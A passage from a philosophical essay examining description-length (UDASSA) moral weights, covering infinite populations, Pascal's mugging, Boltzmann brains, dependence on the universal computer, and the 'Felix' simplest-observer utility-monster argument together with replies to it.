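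Dai used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as his analogy for unequal weights, but he also noticed that it creates a further problem for his measure. If the universe splits at every quantum event, the locator has to specify a branch as well as a place and a time. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, feared that this would make locators so long that a many-worlds universe would contribute essentially nothing to anyone's measure. He suggested that most branches might somehow contain the same people. Alternatively, the many-worlds interpretation might be false and a short pseudo-random number generator might produce all the apparent randomness, but he found neither option very attractive.

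The definition of *m* helps more than he allowed, because it adds up the weights of all the programs with the same output. Most quantum events leave no trace in your brain, so a huge number of branches contain exactly the same observer-moment, and the programs for all of them contribute to its measure.

### An example with invented numbers

Actual description lengths are unknown, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the program for our world is 300 bits long and the address of each human moment in it takes another 150. Describing one moment then takes 450 bits, which gives it a measure of about 2⁻⁴⁵⁰. Eight billion is a little less than 2³³, so one moment from each person alive adds up to a measure of about 2⁻⁴¹⁷.

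If one person's address is 20 bits shorter than everyone else's, her moments count about a million times as much as anybody else's. If it is 33 bits shorter, she counts slightly more than all the others combined. Such a weight-based monster may be an ordinary person with ordinary welfare who happens to be easy to find.

With plain coordinates at a fixed precision, all addresses have the same length, so Alice and Bob count equally. Differences in length come from shortcuts. If the coordinates have a natural starting point, people close to it need fewer digits. Someone next to a unique object can be located by describing that object, as in "the person beside the largest black hole", and people might build such a landmark on purpose. The wiki page *UDASSA* points out that your measure would then change as you move around, though you don't "feel more real" at one end of a park than at the other.

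An observer's weight also depends on the size of the world. If the universe were a thousand times larger and all the extra space were empty, plain coordinates would take ten more bits, and everyone's measure would fall by a factor of about a thousand. Alice and Bob would keep the same weight relative to each other but lose weight relative to observers in other worlds, even though the extra space does nothing to anyone. Adding people doesn't have this effect when coordinates are used to locate observers, since a newcomer who settles in an empty region doesn't make anyone else's coordinates longer. Dai relied on this when he answered Yudkowsky's question about adding one very happy person. But if the shortest locator is a list of all the observers plus a position on the list, a longer list may require longer position numbers for everyone, and Dai's rule would start to behave like average utilitarianism.

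Finney treated the effect of size as a prediction. If you are a random draw from the universal distribution, you should expect to find a universe that isn't much bigger than humans need and doesn't contain vastly more aliens or conscious animals than humans. If this prediction proved correct, that would be evidence that *m* gives the right chance of being someone, but not that people in bigger universes matter less.

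### Infinitely many observers

The theory's main attraction is how it handles infinite populations. If you are equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers, the probabilities can't sum to one, because the total is zero if each probability is zero and infinite if each is higher. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, concluded that the universe might well contain infinitely many observers but that you can't be equally likely to be each of them. The probabilities have to favour some region, and he suggested the neighbourhood of the Big Bang. Bostrom objected that any choice of a preferred point seemed equally arbitrary. Dai compared the choice to a physical constant, which a complete theory has to include even though it is somewhat arbitrary.

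Adding up welfare runs into the same difficulty. Suppose an endless corridor has numbered doors, with one person behind each. The people behind odd-numbered doors are happy, with a utility of 1, and those behind even-numbered doors are miserable, with a utility of −1. In door order, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which does not converge. If you reorder the same people so that you count two happy ones for every miserable one, the sum grows without limit. So the total depends on the order in which you count people.

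Weights based on description length solve this. Suppose the only way to pick someone out is to give the door number in a code that also shows where the number ends. A standard code of this kind takes 1 bit for door 1, 3 bits each for doors 2 and 3, 5 bits each for doors 4 to 7, and so on:

| Doors | Bits per address | Weight of each person | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
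| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The groups' weights add up to 1. (Comparing the corridor with other worlds requires multiplying these weights by the measure of the corridor's own program.) The weighted sum of utilities is now the same whatever order you add them in. In every group after the first, half the people are happy and half are miserable, so their utilities cancel out and the value of the corridor is 1/2.

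That 1/2 comes entirely from the person behind door 1. If everybody swapped moods with a neighbour, so that the people behind the even-numbered doors were the happy ones, the value would be −1/2. Infinitely many people would be happy in either case, but whether the corridor was good overall would depend on the mood of the person behind door 1.

A different code would produce different weights, but no code can make them all equal. If infinitely many people have positive weights with a finite total, only finitely many of them can count for as much as you do, and the rest must count for less. This inequality doesn't have to follow simplicity, though, or be so steep that one person gets half the weight.

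### Promises of enormous numbers of lives

A finite total measure also limits how much weighted utility anyone can promise. If each observer-moment *s* has measure *w*(*s*) and a utility *U*(*s*) between −*B* and *B*, then the sum of *w*(*s*)*U*(*s*) is also between −*B* and *B*, because the measures add up to at most 1. Yudkowsky's mugger can name any number of lives, but if they are all in one world, they have to share that world's measure.

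The limit is high. In the invented example, everyone who ever lives in a 300-bit world shares a measure of 2⁻³⁰⁰, while one moment of everybody now alive has a measure of 2⁻⁴¹⁷. A promise about that world could therefore be worth up to 2¹¹⁷ (more than 10³⁵) times as much as a benefit of the same size to all of us for a moment, though reaching that limit would require the promised lives to have nearly all of the world's short addresses. Still, the weights are enough to reject a promise of astronomically many lives only when the number is far beyond this range. A mugger who promises fewer lives may have to be answered in some other way, for instance by doubting his word.

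In a 2013 online exchange about the mugging, a critic raised the more basic objection that the weighted sum can be infinite even if the weights have a finite total. If utilities grow faster from one moment to the next than the weights shrink, the sum grows without limit. A mugger can exploit this by promising unimaginable bliss to one person instead of ordinary lives to many. The universal distribution doesn't exclude that, so Nozick's original monster, with its enormous *u*, is still possible.

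The critic's other example was someone who wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care about experiences. The reply was that this person should add up the measure of the paperclips instead of their number. That works for paperclips but doesn't help with bliss, and the defender agreed that if single moments can be arbitrarily good, the utilities are unbounded again. So the defence against the mugger needs both the weights and a limit on how good a moment can be. Parfit's doubts about lives millions of times better than ours might support such a limit, but the limit has to come from a theory of welfare.

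The same critic noticed that under UDASSA, which divides the weight unequally, the person whose choice decides the fate of *N* people may have a much higher measure than one of *N* equals would, because "the person with the most lives in his hands" is a fairly short description. So if a mugger really does control the fate of *N* people, the chance of being the one who decides their fate can be higher than about 1 in *N*. A chance of 1 in *N* or less would cancel out the size of the mugger's promise, but a higher one might not.

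### Boltzmann brains

According to some cosmological models, the universe will last forever after the stars burn out, containing only thinly spread, randomly moving particles. Very rarely, some of these particles will come together by chance to form a working brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. It may have false memories of a life on Earth, and it will soon fall apart. Given endless time, infinitely many Boltzmann brains will have exactly the experience you are having now. If they all have the same weight as you, you are almost certainly one of them, and almost all moral concern should go to them.

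UDASSA seems to remove the problem of Boltzmann brains in the same way that it favours the low-numbered doors. In the corridor, everyone from door 2ᵏ onwards has a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The same weighting applies if we number the moments in the history of the universe instead of doors. The wait for a brain to assemble itself by chance is exponential in the number of atoms, and a human brain has about 10²⁶ of them, so even infinitely many Boltzmann brains would share a weight of something like 1 over 2 to the power of 10²⁶.

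An essay on UDASSA made this claim in 2026, and a reader soon corrected it. A locator can find the ordinary you on Earth, as before, and then search the soup for the first exact copy, so it doesn't have to give the date when that Boltzmann brain appears. The extra instruction has a fixed length, however long the wait. If it takes 20 bits, the first copy has about a millionth of your weight, which is far more than the earlier figure. The writer accepted the correction but thought that a share of this size could still be ignored in practice, since people can do almost nothing for a brain in the soup.

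On those figures, the first copies of all eight billion people would together count for as much as about 7,600 ordinary people. That isn't alarming, but the number depends entirely on the 20 bits. Another reader pointed out that a fixed gap could disappear on a different computer that searches the soup by default and needs extra instructions to stay on Earth. The Boltzmann brains would then have the greater weight, and further observation wouldn't change that.

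In *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) avoids counting brains by using the same kind of algorithmic probability to predict what an observer will see next, given everything she has seen so far. He argues that computable regularities in past observations will probably persist, so someone who remembers an orderly world should expect more order, whereas a Boltzmann brain should expect to disintegrate. This may be enough to guide expectations, but it doesn't tell an altruist how much Boltzmann brains should count, because it assigns probabilities to one observer's future and doesn't compare observers.

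### Which computer?

Nobody can calculate *m* exactly. To be sure of an object's description length, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever and there is no general method for telling which. You can get a lower bound by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the measure of the ones that output the object. This bound rises towards the true value, but you never know how far below it you are. If these numbers are moral weights, we can sometimes show that Bob has at least a certain weight, but someone may later find a program for him that is 20 bits shorter, which would mean he matters a million times more than anybody had realised.

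Finney at first thought that approximations were good enough for his purposes. A few days later he worried about a related gap, which he traced to a thought experiment of Dai's. The universal distribution gives zero probability to any universe that no program can generate, and Finney thought we shouldn't build on it unless we are absolutely certain that no such universe exists. If these probabilities are used as moral weights, observers in such a universe would get no weight from their own world, however many of them there were.

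The dependence on a particular computer is a more serious problem. Mathematicians usually treat it as harmless because switching from one computer to another changes any object's measure by at most a fixed factor. Suppose a translation program of *c* bits lets computer B run any program written for computer A. Then anything that takes *L* bits on A takes at most *L* + *c* bits on B, and its measure on B is at least 2⁻ᶜ times its measure on A. The same holds in the other direction with another constant.

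But a fixed factor is enough to reverse an order:

| | Alice's shortest program | Bob's shortest program | Who counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 450 bits | 455 bits | Alice, 32 times as much |
| Computer B | 460 bits | 452 bits | Bob, 256 times as much |

Translation programs of only ten bits would allow this much disagreement. Practical ones run to hundreds or thousands of bits, so with the invented figures, where the world and the address together take 450 bits, switching computers could reverse the ranking of any two people. Finney saw that the computers "can't both be right" about what we should expect to experience. He hoped that one universal computer would someday prove to be the obvious standard, but admitted that this was relatively unlikely.

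The choice of universal computer can also rig the result. The mailing-list message *Computability of consciousness* describes a "measuring engine" that measures the world in such an odd way that the writer's couch maps very simply onto Einstein's brain. More generally, for any string, there is some universal computer that prints it from a very short program. To build one for Alice, take an ordinary universal computer and add a rule about the first bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints Alice's observer-moment and stops. If it is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. The new machine can do everything the old one could with programs one bit longer, so it is still universal. But Alice's moment now has a measure of at least 1/2, and everyone else's has halved. In the invented example, she counts for about 2⁴¹⁷ times as much as the rest of mankind together. The same construction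 works for any other observer.

Requiring a simple computer, without special rules about Alice, depends on a measure of simplicity, which the universal distribution was supposed to provide. Most people would recognize a computer rigged with such rules, but that doesn't tell us how to measure simplicity. We could describe each computer in the language of a standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard.

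In prediction, a poor choice of computer is tolerable because evidence corrects for it. Solomonoff proved that your total expected error has a finite limit, however long you go on predicting. The limit depends on the computer you start with, so a bad one leads to more mistakes at first, but you then recover. Moral weights get no such correction, so if the wrong computer gives Bob a millionth of the weight he ought to have, nothing that happens later will reveal the error.

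### Tables and the number 3

The universal distribution assigns a measure to everything a computer can output, most of which has nothing to do with observers. Finney proposed that you are more likely to be an object with a high measure. He noticed at once that this "seems to suggest that you might be a table, or the number 3". The number 3 has an extremely short program, so its measure is much higher than yours.

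Finney saw no contradiction in the idea of being an unconscious object, since we all spend part of the night unconscious. In practice, though, he recommended considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction is sensible for working out what to expect, because it sets aside possibilities that can't be relevant. It would be hard to defend as a moral rule, because it would exclude a very simple creature for being simple, even if the creature could suffer, and would rule out Felix by definition.

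The wiki page *UDASSA* mentions an alternative that suits ethics better. The number 3 keeps its high measure *w*, but its utility *u* is zero, so it contributes nothing to the weighted sum *V*. The theory of welfare then separates observers from tables, so the measure no longer has to.

The theory of welfare has to distinguish very accurately between things that have welfare and things that don't. Suppose a simple control circuit has a 200-bit description and a one-in-a-billion chance of having any welfare. Its measure is 2²⁵⁰ times that of a human moment in the invented example, so even after dividing by a billion, its expected claims are far greater than those of everyone alive.

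## The argument that the simplest observer outweighs mankind

In August 2013, a short comment on an online forum applied much the same arithmetic as in the control circuit example to a creature that has wishes by definition. The comment combines the idea behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance with Dai's measure, and its argument has four premises:

1. If it makes sense to speak of the chance of being each observer, it is natural to use these chances as weights when we add up different people's utilities, as with the 60% chance of being Alice and the 40% chance of being Bob.
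2. If the chance depends on description length, as in UDASSA, the simplest observer-moments that have wishes get a disproportionate weight, which may exceed that of all mankind.
3. If we someday work out which observer-moments can have wishes, we will probably be able to define the simplest of them. This is Felix.
4. Every parallel version of mankind will discover the same Felix, because its simplicity singles it out.

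Felix is therefore a utility monster, so average utilitarians who accept the premises should agree to sacrifice mankind if that satisfies Felix's wishes.

The name Felix comes from a character in the webcomic SMBC, in which an AI maximises total pleasure and Felix's happiness compounds. His welfare makes him a utility monster like Nozick's, whereas the forum's Felix needs only ordinary wishes and a very large weight. The comment's author told anyone who agreed with the argument to start preparing for Felix's arrival, then asked where the error was.

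### How much simpler Felix has to be

The comment contains no numbers, so this calculation uses the invented example, in which one moment from each person alive has a combined measure of 2⁻⁴¹⁷. If a direct program of 100 bits prints Felix, then Felix has a measure of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and outweighs mankind by a factor of 2³¹⁷, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵. Felix still outweighs mankind when past and future people are included, because everyone who ever lives in a 300-bit world shares at most 2⁻³⁰⁰, and Felix has 2²⁰⁰ times as much as that.

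In general, if Felix has weight *w*_F and would gain *g*, and each person *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and would lose *l*ᵢ, then the weighted sum favours the sacrifice whenever

*w*_F × *g* > *w*₁*l*₁ + *w*₂*l*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*l*ₙ

Suppose all *n* people have descriptions of the same length and lose the same amount *l*. The condition then becomes a requirement on how many bits shorter Felix's description has to be:

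bits saved > log₂ *n* + log₂(*l*/*g*)

Felix needs a 33-bit advantage to outweigh eight billion people when the stakes are equal. If each person loses a thousand times as much as Felix gains, it needs another 10 bits. If each person loses a century of such moments so that Felix can have one good tenth of a second, it needs another 35, because a century contains about 2³⁵ tenths of a second. The total is 78 bits, and a 100-bit Felix has a 350-bit advantage.

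The author thought a weaker form of the argument was still interesting. If there is any mathematical link between simplicity and utility, and humans aren't the simplest possible observers, the details of the link can greatly change the sum. For example, a Felix with a 420-bit description would have only an eighth of mankind's weight but would still count for as much as a billion people.

### Which premises the argument needs

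Without the first premise, Felix is only one creature among billions. Ordinary average utilitarians reject this premise because they give everyone a weight of 1/*n*. The conclusion applies to people who became average utilitarians because of Harsanyi's argument, since they would have to accept whatever odds turned out to be correct behind the veil. It also applies to Dai's version of total utilitarianism, which uses the same unequal measures.

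The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. Any creature with wishes and a description much shorter than 417 bits would outweigh us, whether or not it was the simplest. There may also be many such creatures. One with a 110-bit description has about a thousandth of Felix's weight, so 1,024 of them would match Felix, and there are 2¹¹⁰ strings of that length that might be programs for one. If most of these creatures wanted the opposite of what Felix wants, they could outweigh it. Mankind would still be outweighed, but we would have to find out what most of these creatures wanted before we could sacrifice anything to them.

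The fourth premise holds only if every version of mankind measures simplicity with the same universal computer. Even then, nobody can be sure of an exact description length, so two versions of mankind could agree on the definition of Felix and still serve different creatures. Felix's weight doesn't depend on this premise, but the premise affects whether the parallel versions of mankind can work together for one beneficiary, and which copies of Felix anybody can help.

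### Lone observers without simplicity

Unequal weights can also arise without the second premise. Under SSA, as in Incubator, observers with few others in their world have an advantage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world contains a single observer and a 99% chance that it contains eight billion. The lone observer gets a weight of 0.01. Each of the eight billion gets 0.99 divided by eight billion, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The lone observer counts about 81 million times as much as any one of them, but together they outweigh it by 99 to 1.

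Under SIA, the lone observer loses this advantage. Each possible person's weight is proportional to the probability of their world, regardless of how many others live there, so the lone observer counts for about a hundredth of an ordinary person.

| Rule | Weight relative to one person | Weight relative to all eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, lone observer | 81 million | 1/99 |
| SIA, lone observer | 1/99 | about 1 in 800 billion |
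| Simplicity, 100-bit Felix | 2³⁵⁰ | 2³¹⁷ |

Under SSA, nobody's weight can exceed the probability of their world, so the lone observer in this example would outweigh everyone else together only if its world were more likely than not. Felix can outweigh mankind without meeting any such condition, because short programs have such a large advantage over long ones.

SIA doesn't prevent this, however, if simplicity also determines the probabilities of the worlds. Suppose we treat Felix's direct program as a tiny world with one inhabitant. That world has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻³⁰⁰ for ours. Under SIA every human moment gets the full 2⁻³⁰⁰, with no reduction for the address, and Felix still outweighs eight billion of them by a factor of 2¹⁶⁷. Our world would need more than 2²⁰⁰ observer-moments to outweigh Felix. So the argument doesn't depend on counting people for less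 when they are hard to locate.

### Average utilitarians and solipsism

Average utilitarians have a problem with small worlds even if they ignore anthropic probabilities. Tarsney (2021) shows this in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* by considering what they should do when they aren't sure how many others exist. If solipsism is true, only you exist and you are imagining everyone else. Your own welfare is then the average, so anything you do for yourself has an enormous effect on it.

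In Tarsney's example, an average utilitarian called Ava gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She thinks that if solipsism is false, the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, most of them animals that died long ago. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

| Ava's choice | Gain in average welfare if others exist | Gain if only Ava exists | Expected gain |
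|---|---|---|---|
| Help the thousand others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Ava would almost certainly do a million times more good by helping the others, but helping herself has a thousand times the expected value. In effect, she must treat her own interests as a billion times more important than anyone else's.

One in a billion may look like a suspiciously convenient figure. Tarsney defends it as a lower limit. He thinks we should leave at least a 10% chance that our common-sense view of the world is fundamentally wrong, and give at least a tenth of that to alternatives that someone has already thought of. This leaves 1% to divide among them. Solipsism isn't vastly less plausible than the others, and there aren't millions of them, so its share should be at most a few orders of magnitude below 1%. (In his informal poll on social media, the people who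 gave an exact figure had a median of 1%.)

Averaging amounts to weighting people by their chances under SSA, so Ava's weight has the same limit as the lone observer's. If she could give one unit each to more than a billion others, she ought to help them. Tarsney's argument leads to egoism because real people can hardly ever help that many.

The same problem arises in cases less extreme than solipsism. Tarsney considers an average utilitarian who is 99% sure that 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare will exist in total, and gives a 1% chance to there being only 10²⁰. An improvement in welfare raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller population. Weighted by the odds, it still matters 10²⁸ times as much there, so she should act almost entirely on the hypothesis she considers very unlikely. Caspar Oesterheld had already noticed the problem with solipsism in a 2017 blog post, and Pruss (2025)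 found a parallel in the theory of knowledge. If the aim is to make people's beliefs accurate on average, your own belief affects the average much more when there are few believers, so you seem to have a reason to believe that there are few.

People who add up welfare without averaging tend to err in the other direction. Tomasik argues in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that we should act as if the universe is really big, because we and our copies would then have far more beings to help.

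One way out for Ava is to change how she handles risk. Teruji Thomas has suggested ranking prospects by their expected total utility divided by their expected population. This is equivalent to weighting people by their chances under SIA, and it makes Ava generous again. But Tarsney shows that it can favour an option that leads to a lower average whatever happens. Suppose a fair coin decides who will exist:

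| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 person with welfare 10 | 9 people with welfare 20 |
| Option 2 | 9 people with welfare 11 | 1 person with welfare 21 |

Option 2 has the higher average whether the coin lands heads or tails, but Thomas's rule scores option 1 at 190/10 = 19 and option 2 at 120/10 = 12. An average utilitarian can hardly accept this ranking, but a total utilitarian can, because nine people with 20 units each have far more total welfare than one person with 21.

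Tarsney leaves three possibilities open: average utilitarianism is wrong, it needs a special theory of risk, or we have discovered an impartial argument for selfishness. Someone who accepts the premises about Felix has similar options, but the third is much less comfortable. Ava favours Ava, and if Bob reasons the same way, he favours Bob, so each gets something out of the theory. But with Felix, they both favour the same creature. Barta says that utilitarianism becomes pure egoism for a utility monster and self-destruction for everybody else, and this then applies to Felix.

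### Whose sum is it?

One of the first people to reply to the 2013 comment asked how being persuaded by it would help with his own goals. He didn't care about Felix for its own sake, and Felix couldn't cooperate with him in any meaningful way, so he saw no reason to maximise the combined utility of all possible agents. He was asked in response how his own aggregate weighed agents, since that seemed to be what the argument was about.

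This is a fair answer to anyone who cares about more than one person. Giving Felix zero weight is as much a choice as counting everybody equally, and it needs a reason. The two reasons offered would also exclude other people, since many people don't care about strangers in distant countries and babies can't cooperate with anyone. But the critic could choose weights without using anthropic probabilities, for example by giving equal weight to everyone he might affect. If he is an egoist, he doesn't need an aggregate unless he is unsure who he is.

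Another reader thought the mistake was to treat probability as just a unit, without keeping track of what it is a probability of, and for whom. 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is roughly a computer's chance of printing Felix. It is harder to say for whom this is the chance of being Felix, since anyone who remembers a human childhood is sure they are not Felix.

Tomasik describes an agent called George, who knows only that the sky is blue and the grass is green. George could be any agent on any planet who has seen exactly that, so he should divide his probability among those agents and give none to agents whose experience he knows is different from his own. In Tomasik's view, we should use everything we know when we estimate where we are, and comparing ourselves with a wider group is only a workaround for having too little information. By this standard, the chance that you are Felix is zero. The person with a 60% chance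 of being Alice, by contrast, can't tell whether she is Alice or Bob, and much of the first premise's appeal comes from that case. The figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is a prior, the probability before you take account of any experience, so it describes the position of an imaginary observer behind a veil, whose odds may not be fair to real people.

We may not even need the anthropic probabilities. In a technical report on anthropic decision theory, Armstrong argues that a few principles settle many anthropic problems once we have fully specified the decision, and that we don't first have to work out the probability of being a particular observer. If this is right, the first premise has no probabilities to turn into weights. But a full specification must include how much the people involved care about one another, so we would still have to settle the question of weights, as a question about their values.

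A third objection was that if you can simply point at Bob, it is unclear why the length of a program that finds him should matter. But pointing works only because you and Bob share surroundings that connect your finger to him. If weights depended on how easy it was to point at someone, they would change with who was pointing, and your neighbours would count for more than people overseas. With the universal distribution, people who use the same computer at least assign the same weights.

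### Could anything so simple have wishes?

We don't know whether a 100-bit program for a creature with wishes exists, because the figure is invented. But it isn't obviously too short, since in the same example 300 bits are enough for a world with all of mankind in it. The shortest program for Felix might similarly generate a very simple world and pick out a creature in it. We can't find out by checking every 100-bit string, because there are about 10³⁰ of them.

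If we had a complete list of what short programs print, we would still have to decide which items on it have wishes. Tomasik doubts that there is a sharp line even for observers. He asks whether a computer program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, or an arrow that points at itself, or two mirrors that face each other. He thinks consciousness is a label that our brains put on some physical processes, rather than something a process either has or lacks. If the same is true of wishes, there may be no fact about which creature is the simplest one that has them, in which case the third premise fails.

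This doesn't necessarily help mankind. If wishing comes in degrees, we could multiply each candidate's utility by the degree to which it wishes for anything. But a 50-bit program has about 10¹⁵ times the weight of a 100-bit one like Felix's, so its output would replace Felix unless Felix's degree of wishing is greater by at least that factor. Something simpler still might then replace that output, and things that barely have wishes would probably end up controlling the sum. Uncertainty about whether Felix has wishes doesn't help mankind much either. With equal stakes, a 100-bit Felix would outweigh mankind as long as the probability that it has any wishes exceeded 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶.

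A more promising reply is that a very simple creature can't have much at stake. Perhaps Felix has one wish and feels only a flicker of satisfaction when it comes true, whereas a person can lose friends, plans and decades of life. That seems plausible, but the difference would have to be enormous. Suppose the stakes are proportional to the amount of information in a mind, with ten billion bits for a human brain and 100 for Felix. A person then has a hundred million times as much to lose, which cancels only 27 of the 350 bits by which Felix's description is shorter. To cancel all 350, the stakes would have to double with every additional bit of description, because the weight halves with each one. If Alice took one more bit to describe than Bob, her headache would then be twice as bad as his and her weight half of his, so the two headaches would count equally.

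## The reply that we can affect only the local copy

In the discussion below the 2013 comment, Dai replied that even if Felix has real wishes and as much at stake as anyone, it has no claim on us unless we can do something for it.

### Felix in many places

Felix is a pattern, and copies of it may exist in many universes and quantum branches. The universal distribution adds up the contributions of all the programs that output an observer-moment, so Felix's measure is the sum of its copies' contributions. Dai pointed out that each version of mankind can causally influence only the copy in its own universe or branch. He thought that copy's measure shouldn't be much higher than a single human's, so no version of mankind has a reason to treat Felix as a utility monster.

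That leaves the question of where the rest of the weight comes from. If Felix is very simple, Dai said, most of its measure may come from a very short program that just outputs Felix, with no world around it. Humans can do nothing to make this copy happier, so its existence makes no difference to what they should do. (He also thought that a joint decision by all the parallel versions of mankind would raise the costs along with the benefits.)

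The reply fits the theory that produced Felix. Finney favoured the world and locator for human observer-moments because he guessed that no other program that short could output anything that complex. This reasoning doesn't apply to Felix, which isn't complex. So nearly all of Felix's weight comes from a program that nobody can influence, whereas nearly all of a person's weight comes from a world where other people can affect her.

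### Only changes count

We judge an act by the difference it makes. If it changes each individual's utility by Δ*u*ᵢ, the weighted sum changes by

Δ*V* = *w*₁Δ*u*₁ + *w*₂Δ*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙΔ*u*ₙ

Anyone whose utility is the same whichever act we choose adds nothing to the difference between the acts' totals, however large their weight. Nozick's utility monster would be just as harmless in a galaxy we couldn't reach, because it would add more than anyone else to every total, but always by the same amount.

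Suppose everyone alive gives up one unit of welfare for a moment so that the Felix in our world can gain one unit. The direct program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the sacrifice changes nothing in that program, so its term is zero. If the shortest way to find our local Felix is by its address, its description takes 300 + 150 = 450 bits, the same as a person's. The weighted gain is then 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ and the weighted loss is 2⁻⁴¹⁷, more than eight billion times as large. The same sacrifice looked right when the gain had the direct program's weight, because the gain was then 2³¹⁷ times the loss.

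The local Felix might even count for less than a person. Finney thought a world's contribution to an observer-moment depends partly on how much of the world's resources that moment takes up. If Felix fits into a thousandth of the volume of a brain, an address precise enough to locate it needs about ten more bits than the address of a brain, so Felix has about a thousandth of a person's moral weight.

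Measure belongs to a string, and identical copies are the same string, so it is slightly inaccurate to treat the two Felixes as separate entries in the sum. Correcting this doesn't change the answer. A satisfied Felix and a disappointed Felix are different strings, so cheering up the local copy moves 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ of measure from the disappointed string to the satisfied one, while the direct programs go on printing both as before. The weighted sum therefore rises by 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ times the difference in utility between the two strings.

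Dai's argument about the direct program seems right to me as long as Felix's welfare consists in how Felix feels. It is less secure if utility is the satisfaction of wishes, since you can satisfy a wish without affecting the person who has it, as when you keep up a garden for a dead man who wanted it kept up. Another reader's short version of the reply covers this possibility by adding that Felix doesn't care what happens here, as well as being almost certainly outside our causal reach.

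Suppose the Felix from the direct program wants every world to be full of spheres, and cares about each world in proportion to its measure. Our world then makes up 2⁻³⁰⁰ of what it cares about. If filling our world with spheres fully satisfies that part of the wish, the gain is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, about 131,000 times the value of one moment from everybody alive. If a moment lasts a tenth of a second, that gain would justify taking about three and a half hours from each of us, though not our whole lives. A 100-bit creature may be too simple to have such a wish, but a wish about all worlds needn't include a description of ours.

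Average utilitarians, to whom the 2013 comment was addressed, face another exception when their choices affect who exists. If the average covers every observer and Felix has nearly all the measure, the average is very close to Felix's own utility. Adding a person less happy than Felix lowers it slightly, so a contented Felix beyond our reach would give average utilitarians a reason not to have children. But any sufficiently large and happy population in a distant galaxy has the same effect on an ordinary average. The problem therefore comes from averaging, and Dai's version of total utilitarianism avoids it.

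### Addresses and patterns

The comment's author at first rejected all of this, answering that Felix should take far less code to find than any of us, even if we consider only one copy of Earth. Dai asked whether he was thinking of two different kinds of locator: for Felix, a program that contains a short description of Felix and searches our world for a match, and for a human, a program that gives coordinates in space and time.

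With a pattern locator, Felix's simplicity also increases its weight inside our world. If the search code takes 20 bits, the program needs 420 bits in total, including 300 for the world and 100 for the description of Felix.

| How the program gets to Felix | Bits | Weight relative to one person | Weight relative to mankind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct program | 100 | 2³⁵⁰ | 2³¹⁷ |
| Address in our world | 450 | 1 | about 1 in 8.6 billion |
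| Pattern, with 20 bits of search code | 420 | about 1.1 billion | 1/8 |
| Pattern, with 10 bits of search code | 410 | about 1.1 trillion | 128 |

At 420 bits, the local Felix counts for about a billion people but still loses to mankind when the stakes are equal. With ten bits fewer, it outweighs mankind 128 times. In general, Felix outweighs *n* people if

address − (description + search code) > log₂ *n*

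where all the lengths are in bits and the address is a person's. The cost of the world program is the same for everyone in it, so it cancels out.

Dai answered that which locator is shorter probably depends on the language, just as the ranking of Alice and Bob depends on the computer. Even if a standard language existed and favoured Felix, he said, people could put something easy to recognise in their brains, though he admitted this was hardly less counterintuitive than the monster. The commenter agreed that much of this was strange. He noted that the shortest program for a particular human might also work by matching a pattern, and said he no longer knew what was right.

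A complete pattern for a human brain would be useless as a locator, because it would be as long as the scan that the locator is supposed to output. But a partial pattern can be enough, because the program copies out whatever it finds, and so the pattern only has to distinguish its target from everything else. If there are 2¹⁵⁰ places to look, ruling out the others with arbitrary detail takes about 150 bits, which is no shorter than an address. A pattern saves bits only when the target has a very rare feature that can be described briefly.

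Felix might have such a feature because of its simplicity. Some people might too, like the person beside the largest black hole, but most of us probably don't. Another reader of the comment drew the same distinction, suggesting that the ease of picking a mind out from the rest of the universe matters, not the mind's simplicity.

*UDASSA* also mentions a locator that finds the first moment of a life and then follows the person's consciousness from there. This would output an entire life efficiently, since the program wouldn't have to repeat the full date for each moment. It doesn't help much with a single moment in middle age, because the program still needs the address of the first moment and a count of how far to follow.

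### How much code a search needs

The length of the search code is the least certain number in the pattern locator. A program that generates our world might output it at a scale far smaller than atoms, and the locator would have to identify Felix in that output. A human address also needs instructions for this, which the invented figure of 150 bits is meant to include. But a pattern search has to apply its instructions everywhere, including to things that may not be minds.

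*UDASSA* illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who credits it to his former student Andy Drucker. Some kinds of encryption let a computer work on data without decrypting it. In the thought experiment, someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. Anyone without the key would see the computer turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings.

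A locator could still extract your observer-moments by finding the key first, but it would need two addresses. The wiki page adds that a brick wall is different because no key to a mind in it ever existed. Anyone who claimed to find a mind there would have to write the key into the locator.

If we ran Felix in encrypted form, finding it by its address and the key's address would take 300 + 150 + 150 = 600 bits, and a short pattern search would miss it. So 20 bits of search code are enough only if Felix is in a form that such simple code can read. If the code for reading it took 50 bits, the pattern locator would be 450 bits long, no shorter than the locator that uses the address.

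### What a local match would change

Suppose the search code takes only ten bits, and nothing in our world matches a satisfied Felix until we build one. Once we do, the 410-bit program finds a match, which adds 2⁻⁴¹⁰ to the measure of satisfied Felix. The direct program already gives that string about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so building one increases its total by about one part in 2³¹⁰.

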